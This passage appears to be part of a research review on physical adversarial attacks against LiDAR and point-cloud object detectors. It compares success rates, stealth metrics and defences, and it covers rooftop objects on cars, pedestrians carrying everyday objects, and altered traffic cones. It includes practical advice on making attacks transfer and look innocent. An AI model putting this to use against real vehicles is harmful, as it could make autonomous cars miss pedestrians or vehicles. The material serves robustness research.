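Researchers in this area use different sensors, detectors and definitions of success, and few share their code. Cheng and colleagues tried to describe the attacks in a common framework. They define an attack as a search for one physically feasible mesh that makes a detector perform as badly as possible over many scenes. Their test case was a sphere-based object on a car roof, like that of Tu and colleagues.

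An attack can make a detector fail by pushing its predicted box away from the car or by lowering its confidence that the box contains a car. Lowering the confidence usually worked better. Against PointPillars, for instance, it had success rates of 23% to 26% on boxes seen from above, compared with about 16% for moving the box.

These percentages don't mean that a quarter of the cars disappeared. Cheng and colleagues define success as the proportional drop in mean average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding real cars and penalises false detections:

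success = ( original precision − precision under attack ) / original precision

PointPillars scored 86.8% without an attack, so a success rate of 23.6% means its score fell to about 66%. When Cheng and colleagues reran Tu and colleagues' rooftop attack on PointPillars, they measured a success rate of 12% for boxes seen from above and 36% for full 3D boxes. Tu and colleagues had reported 58%. The two studies defined success differently and used different search methods, so this isn't a failed replication, but it shows that a success rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

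The most useful control is a plain sphere on the roof. Against PV-RCNN, the sphere reduced bird's-eye-view precision by 6.5%, while the optimised object from the rerun attack reduced it by only 2.3%. In scans from the CARLA driving simulator, the sphere did at least as well as every optimised shape against PV-RCNN and two other detectors. For some detectors, then, much of the effect comes from having something bulky on the roof. The optimised shapes did clearly better than the sphere against PointPillars and PointRCNN.

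Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and put it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR. They describe the transfer from simulation as successful but give no physical success rate, and they leave physical tests out of their standard protocol because they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Their simulations ignore how strongly each surface reflects the laser. Real sensors record this and some detectors use it, so an object's material could change the result.

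Shared tests of this kind are becoming more common. *ATLAS* (2026) is a large benchmark for attacks on LiDAR perception. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer detectors under attacks designed for LiDAR and found the newer ones just as vulnerable, despite their higher accuracy in ordinary conditions.

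### Larger objects transfer better

Cheng and colleagues also measured each rooftop object's volume, smoothness and footprint (the area it covers when seen from above), and how far its vertices had moved from the starting sphere. None of these was clearly related to the attack's success when the attacker had optimised the object against the detector under attack.

When objects were tested on a different detector, those with a larger footprint consistently had a higher success rate for boxes seen from above. The other three properties had no consistent effect on the 3D results. This is probably because many detectors summarise the scene as a map seen from above. A wide object disturbs a large part of that map whatever the network does next, while a pattern tuned to one network's weaknesses has no such general effect.

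This is a correlation across finished objects that also differed in other ways. But when Cheng and colleagues varied the size of the starting sphere in a separate test, larger spheres made stronger attacks. They recommend enlarging the footprint to improve transfer.

Extra size helps the rooftop object because it only has to interfere with the detection of the car beneath it. Size had the opposite effect in LiDAR-Adv, where the 75 cm object was harder to hide than the 50 cm one. There, the object itself had to go undetected, and a larger surface gave the detector more evidence of it.

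An attacker who doesn't know which detector the victim uses has a reason to choose a large object. Wider objects are also easier to see, so the attacker has a reason to find an innocent explanation for it.

### OBJVanish: combining ordinary objects

*OBJVANISH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for combinations of a pedestrian and everyday objects that make LiDAR detectors miss the pedestrian, instead of using small deformations. The laser still hits the person and the objects, but the detector doesn't recognise the resulting points as a pedestrian.

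The first experiments, run in the CARLA driving simulator, tested what makes pedestrians hard to detect. Six detectors found an ordinary pedestrian 76% to 96% of the time. Changing the pedestrian's shape or reflectivity lowered this rate, but by very different amounts for different detectors. Adding objects lowered it to between 10% and 38% for every detector. In another test, covering the torso with simple blocks caused misses 80% of the time, compared with 78% for the feet and 52% for the head.

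Their attack describes each combination with a verb, an object and a position, such as holding an umbrella above the head. A text-to-3D model turns the description into a shape, which a simulator adds to a LiDAR scene. The detector's confidence then guides the search for a better description. Because words are discrete, the attack gives each candidate word a weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The descriptions draw on 13 real objects, so people can act out the result without printing anything.

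In simulation, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time against PointRCNN, compared with 79.3% for Li and colleagues' own version of the rooftop attack. Combinations optimised against PointRCNN succeeded 87.7% of the time on average across six detectors. Random combinations averaged 71.0%, so most of the effect comes from carrying an object at all, and the search adds about 17 percentage points. An attack counts as successful only if the detector draws no box or draws one that barely overlaps the pedestrian, which is a stricter definition than Tu and colleagues used.

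The researchers ran the physical test at a driving test site with five participants and a 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary vehicle. One person carried the chosen object while walking towards the vehicle, and the researchers tested ten poses. They reported success rates of 82% to 91% in physical settings, depending on the detector.

The same table lists higher success rates for 32-beam and 64-beam sensors, but Li and colleagues name only the 128-beam sensor, so the other figures may come from simulation or thinned-out data. They also don't report how often the detectors missed the same people without the objects. The results for simulated pedestrians suggest that this rate would be much lower, but detectors often behave differently on real data.

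### Ordinary-looking objects

In these attacks, stealth mostly means looking plausible. Cao and colleagues wanted the cone in MSF-ADV to pass for a worn or slightly broken one, and they didn't change its colour because unusual colours would attract attention.

They are also the only one of these five groups to report a test with people, in which they asked 105 online participants about the altered cone. Participants generally judged it as innocent as the original and less suspicious than some ordinary cones with broken shapes. Suspicion is a sensible thing to measure because the object has to stand on a road without anyone removing it. The test doesn't show that people would fail to notice the changes, and it didn't include the bench or the toy car.

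Tu and colleagues write that a person could easily tell what their altered couches and canoes were. They checked this with a PointNet classifier, which labelled the objects correctly 92% to almost 100% of the time. Moving a couch's surface by 3 cm probably wouldn't disguise it, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the couch looks odd. Their more effective sphere-based object doesn't resemble any common cargo.

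Cheng and colleagues measure invisibility by their four geometric properties. One of these, the change from the starting sphere, is a poor measure of stealth because a sphere 1.4 m wide on a car roof would be conspicuous even before the attack changed it.

Li and colleagues claim that their combinations are stealthier than optimised meshes because they consist of recognisable objects. This is believable for someone with an umbrella or a large box. But their list of objects also includes a swimming ring and a teddy bear, and the search rewards only failed detection, so it can choose a combination that would make people stare. They didn't test the claim with observers, and they leave attacks on cameras to future work.

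## How the attacks compare in success and stealth

Researchers have compared several attacks on ModelNet40 classifiers, usually reporting a success rate and one or two distance scores for each. They use the distance scores as a proxy for how noticeable the changes are to people, but an object with a low score can still look obviously wrong.

### What distance scores miss

Take 1,024 points from the 10 cm box, scaled to fit a sphere of radius one. If an attacker moves one point outwards by 0.3, it hangs 2.6 cm above the surface. If the attacker instead moves every point outwards by 0.0094, the box becomes about 1.6 mm wider, which hardly anyone would notice. Both changes have the same mean squared displacement:

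0.3² / 1,024 ≈ 0.0094² ≈ 0.000088

Moving the points alternately in and out by 0.0094 gives that value too, but a surface rebuilt from them would be rough.

The Chamfer distance wrongly ranks the stray point as a smaller change than the wider box, at about 0.00009 against 0.00018. This is because it measures in both directions between the original and altered clouds, and widening the box adds to both measurements, while the stray point adds almost entirely to one. The Hausdorff distance ranks them correctly, but it depends only on the point farthest from the other cloud.

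Random sampling also adds to the Chamfer distance. Two separate samples of 1,024 points from the same unaltered box would be about 0.005 apart. Miao and colleagues report averages from 0.0031 to 0.0066 in their main comparison of four attacks on PointNet. They don't say whether they compared fresh samples or matching points. If they used fresh samples of about 1,024 points, much of each value could be sampling noise.

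The other common scores have different weaknesses:

| Score | What raises it | What it can miss | Attack that minimises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | A large average gap between the clouds | A single spike | Mesh Attack and GeoA3, among others |
| Gaussian curvature distance | Dents and spikes that change the angles at a vertex | Gradual stretching, straight folds | ε-ISO |
| Neighbour distance | Points far from their neighbours | A smooth change to the whole shape | KNN attack |
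| CSD, the curvature-variation score | Changes in how unevenly the surface bends | Changes to parts that were already intricate | HiT-ADV |

Neighbour distance doesn't involve the original at all. If an attacker replaced the box with an ordinary vase, the score could still be excellent.

### Attacks do best on their own measures

In the tests by Lou and colleagues, the KNN attack had the lowest neighbour distance on ModelNet40 against both PointNet and DGCNN, but against DGCNN it also had the highest CSD of the ten attacks, at 3.23. HiT-ADV had the lowest CSD, and its hiding penalty helps to reduce that measure.

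Wen and colleagues used their own roughness score. For each point, they fit a plane through its neighbours and average the neighbours' distances from that plane, then report the largest value in the cloud. In the digital test on PointNet, GeoA3 scored 0.097 and the KNN attack 0.160. After reconstruction and resampling, GeoA3's surface version scored 0.102 and the KNN attack 0.103. Scores can't be compared across the two tests because they used different numbers of points, but GeoA3's advantage over the KNN attack almost disappeared in the second test.

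CSD can be roughly checked against human judgement, with mixed results. On PointNet, CSD was 0.95 for Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack and 1.71 for GeoA3, which suggests that the point-shifting attack is harder to notice. But people in the study by Wen and colleagues usually judged GeoA3's results to look more like the original. The CSD figures come from untargeted attacks and the human judgements from targeted ones, so this difference may partly explain the conflict. CSD did agree with the later plausibility study, in which people preferred HiT-ADV to ε-ISO.

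Papers can repeat claims of invisibility without any new test. For example, *PWAVEP* (2026), a paper on defending against these attacks, describes HiT-ADV's changes as visually imperceptible, although Lou and colleagues didn't test this with observers.

Changes can also score well on a measure but be useless on a real object. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds Guided by Point-to-Surface Field* (2024) attributes visible changes to points leaving the surface, so its attack repeatedly moves them back. This makes sense for a digital cloud, but resampling would undo the changes.

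### Four attacks on PointNet

Miao and colleagues compared four attacks designed with physical objects in mind. All were white-box and targeted, and the success rates come from pseudo-physical tests:

| Attack | Success rate | Chamfer distance | Gaussian curvature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 14.78% | 0.0034 | 0.0096 |
| GeoA3 | 19.65% | 0.0066 | 0.0037 |
| Mesh Attack | 88.10% | 0.0054 | 0.0048 |
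| ε-ISO | 98.45% | 0.0031 | 0.0004 |

ε-ISO leads in every column. Its curvature distance is about a ninth of the next lowest, but the attack minimises exactly that quantity. Its Chamfer distance, which it doesn't minimise, is only 9% below the KNN attack's. Against PointNet++, the KNN attack had the lower Chamfer distance (0.0027 against 0.0040), despite the rough surfaces it produces.

The KNN and GeoA3 rows may combine results from different objects. Their success rates match those reported by Wen and colleagues to the second decimal place on all three classifiers, so Miao and colleagues almost certainly copied them. Wen and colleagues reported neither of the two distances for that test, so the distances must come from separate calculations. It is also unclear whether the averages include failed attacks, and about 85% of the KNN attacks on PointNet failed.

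The jump from 20% to 88% mostly supports attacking a mesh directly, since the KNN attack and GeoA3 require reconstruction, while Mesh Attack and ε-ISO don't. The ten-point gap between Mesh Attack and ε-ISO is harder to explain because they differ in more than the curvature loss. Zhang and colleagues raised Mesh Attack's success rate by 11 percentage points just by removing its Chamfer loss, which ε-ISO doesn't use. ε-ISO's higher success rate therefore isn't good evidence that the curvature loss helps, although its smoother-looking objects may be.

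HiT-ADV doesn't belong in this table because its 100% success rate comes from untargeted digital tests.

### Conflicting results under defences

Miao and colleagues report that ε-ISO fooled PointNet 79.85% of the time after SRS, which discards random points, and 78.55% after DUP-Net. For what is nominally the same attack, Lou and colleagues report 26.16% and 19.61%. In each pair below, the figure from Miao and colleagues comes first and the one from Lou and colleagues second:

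| Attack on PointNet | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 32.2% / 99.7% | 24.3% / 84.7% | 13.4% / 28.2% | 11.3% / 21.3% |
| GeoA3 | 40.9% / 100% | 3.3% / 40.7% | 33.2% / 18.8% | 12.0% / 13.7% |
| Mesh Attack | 93.4% / 96.6% | 87.4% / 25.7% | 89.9% / 18.0% | 78.3% / 18.5% |
| ε-ISO | 99.8% / 97.2% | 79.9% / 26.2% | 85.4% / 19.8% | 78.6% / 19.6% |
| HiT-ADV | – / 100% | – / 85.0% | – / 87.9% | – / 72.3% |

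Lou and colleagues ran ε-ISO on point clouds and noted that the results looked poor, with points bunching together and surface detail disappearing. But ε-ISO calculates curvature from the angles of triangles, and its edge loss also needs triangles, which point clouds don't have. It isn't clear what replaced them.

The stated goals also differed. Lou and colleagues ran untargeted attacks, while Miao and colleagues say they focus on targeted ones. However, all four of Miao and colleagues' undefended success rates are higher in this test than in their main comparison, with the KNN attack at 32.15% instead of 14.78%. They may have counted any wrong label as a success in this test, but they don't explain the difference.

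Lou and colleagues also adjusted every attack until it succeeded more than 96% of the time without a defence. Similar success rates don't make the attacks equally strong. Suppose a classifier mislabels one altered chair by a margin of 1 and another by a margin of 30. Both count as successes, but a filter that shifts the scores by 5 could undo only the first. HiT-ADV's target margin is 30. If the other attacks used smaller target margins, that would help explain why their success rates fell more under the defences.

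Resampling may also matter. Lou and colleagues created each adversarial cloud against an undefended classifier and then filtered the finished cloud. If the attack relied on particular points, removing some of them could break it. An attack on a mesh has to work with random samples of the surface, so discarding random points should weaken it less. HiT-ADV has its own resampling step, but the paper describes using it only for the physical test, so that step probably doesn't explain HiT-ADV's good results here.

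The filters may have differed in strength, since neither paper's main text says how many points SRS or SOR removed. Wen and colleagues found that GeoA3's success against PointNet fell as SOR removed more points, from 83% with 1% removed to 53% at 5%, 32% at 10% and 12% at 20%.

Of these differences, input type has the best evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran Mesh Attack on real meshes, and PointNet mislabelled 93% of the results after SRS, 94% after SOR and 81% after DUP-Net. These error rates count any wrong label and include some objects that PointNet would have mislabelled without the attack. Even so, they are close to the rates Miao and colleagues reported and far above the 18% to 26% that Lou and colleagues found.

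In the tests by Lou and colleagues, both mesh attacks also performed much like Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack. After SRS, the three succeeded 24% to 26% of the time against PointNet and 31% to 36% of the time against DGCNN. One would expect this if the mesh attacks, without their meshes, had turned into ordinary point-shifting attacks. However, against a PointNet trained on adversarial examples, the point-shifting attack succeeded 61% of the time, Mesh Attack 24% and ε-ISO 30%.

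So input type is a likely cause, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown. Measuring this would require running ε-ISO on both meshes and point clouds, with the same goal, margin and filters.

*Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* reports a third set of tests, in which the success rates of both ε-ISO and HiT-ADV fell to around 20% in some settings under defences such as SOR and DUP-Net. That is close to Lou and colleagues' result for ε-ISO, but far below what they reported for HiT-ADV, their own attack. Mesh Attack is the only one of the three that has also done well in a rival team's tests. Miao and colleagues found it slightly more successful than their own ε-ISO after SRS and SOR, but less successful after IF-Defense (49.1% against 60.5%).

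HiT-ADV's clearest advantage was against adversarial training, where it succeeded 99.76% of the time on PointNet. That training used clouds with individually shifted points, so it probably did little to prepare PointNet for broad deformations.

### What happened to the real objects

The physical tests differ even more than the digital ones:

| Attack | Objects | How the researchers chose them | Sensor | Result | Human judgement |
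|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted turtle and baseball | 2 | Demonstrations | Camera, 100 photographs each | Target label in 82% and 59% | None |
| KNN | "Several" | Already successful in software | 3D scanner | No rate | None |
| GeoA3, surface version | 15 | Already successful in software | 3D scanner | 11 of 15 | 128 people, but for the basic version |
| Mesh Attack | 15 | Already successful in software | HandySCAN 700 | 12 of 15 | None |
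| ε-ISO with MaxOT | 50 | At random from the rotation test | EinScan-SE | 80.12%, number of trials not given | None |
| HiT-ADV | Not given | Not given | 3D scanner | Pictures only | None for the prints |
| LiDAR-Adv | 1 | Demonstration | LiDAR on a car, 36 scans | Missed in all 36 | None |
| Altered traffic cone | 1, at reduced scale | Demonstration | Camera and LiDAR, 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 | 105 people, from rendered pictures |

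Combining the printing results with the earlier success rates gives an overall success rate of roughly 14% for GeoA3, 72% for Mesh Attack and 66% to 80% for ε-ISO. The two mesh attacks clearly outperform GeoA3, but the data don't show which of the two is better. ε-ISO may have had the harder task, since its printed objects came from a test under rotation.

A hundred photographs of one turtle give a good estimate of how reliably it fools the model, but very little information about other objects. Testing fifteen different prints is a better way to measure how widely an attack works, although it gives less information about how reliably each print fools the model.

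Tests of the turtle, LiDAR-Adv and the cone all included unaltered objects for comparison. Wen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues report no scans of ordinary prints, so bad scans could explain some of their successes. This matters little if they counted only the target label, because a bad scan would seldom produce that one label out of 39 wrong ones, but much more if they counted any wrong label, since a chair leg missing from the scan could be enough to cause an error.

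The evidence for stealth and the evidence for physical success often come from different versions of an attack. ε-ISO's low scores in the four-attack comparison come from its basic version, but the printed objects came from versions made to withstand rotation. Those versions have a higher average Chamfer distance than Mesh Attack (0.0074 versus 0.0054), though their curvature distance (0.0009) is still lower. Wen and colleagues showed people point clouds from the basic GeoA3 but printed objects from the surface version.

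### What the physical attacks share

Most of the attacks that worked on real objects were optimised under changing conditions. EOT varied the turtle's pose and lighting, Mesh Attack drew new points at every step, and MaxOT searched for harmful rotations. Both LiDAR attacks were optimised over many positions. GeoA3's surface version did none of this and had by far the lowest overall success rate, though reconstruction also put it at a disadvantage.

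The kind of change attackers make depends on the sensor. They can use paint against a camera. Against a close-range scanner they can use bumps a few millimetres across, but against a car's LiDAR they use larger objects or changes of several centimetres.

The standard of stealth also varies. The ModelNet40 attacks are usually designed to produce an object that resembles the original, while Cao and colleagues and Li and colleagues want objects that look plausible on a road. A visibly dented cone could look plausible on a road and still fail a side-by-side comparison with the original.

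### What observers have judged

Several studies have asked people about adversarial objects, but few have asked whether they could tell that someone had altered one. *MeshAdv* and *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) tested people only on whether they could still recognise the objects. For the second paper, researchers made two versions of each of 30 objects, one with an altered shape and one with an altered texture. Ten people named the category of each version, giving 600 answers.

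*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) tested whether people, in groups of 200, could guess the label a machine had given to an adversarial image. One experiment used 106 images from Athalye and colleagues' work, with the three most successful views of each. This differs from testing stealth, because guessing that a turtle was labelled "rifle" is separate from finding the turtle odd, and a person might do either without the other.

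In their similarity test, Wen and colleagues showed the two adversarial versions in random order and limited each person to 30 trials. Participants had to choose one, so someone who thought both looked terrible still added a vote for the better one.

Cao and colleagues came closer to a bystander's point of view. They showed people rendered pictures of four red cones: the original, the adversarial one and two ordinary cones with broken shapes. They asked whether each one was a valid traffic cone. The broken cones helped show how much damage people would accept. But participants saw the cones only on a screen, and the study covered just one adversarial shape.

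*Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) has the most direct test of visibility, though for a different kind of attack. In a backdoor attack, someone alters training data so that the model will later respond to a hidden trigger. Researchers mixed clean and altered clouds and asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that someone had modified each one. The study used point clouds rather than solid objects.

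No one seems to have published a study in which people tried to tell adversarial prints from ordinary ones. Researchers could adapt the design of *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial photographs. Each participant uses a five-point scale to rate 106 images, including real images, adversarial images and six attention checks. *SCOOTER* excludes anyone who fails two or more of the checks.

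To test whether people notice the changes to printed shapes, researchers would need to make the altered and unaltered objects on the same printer, because printing leaves marks of its own. If people said that 60% of the adversarial vases looked altered, but said the same about 55% of the ordinary vases, the attack would be harder to spot than the 60% figure alone suggests.
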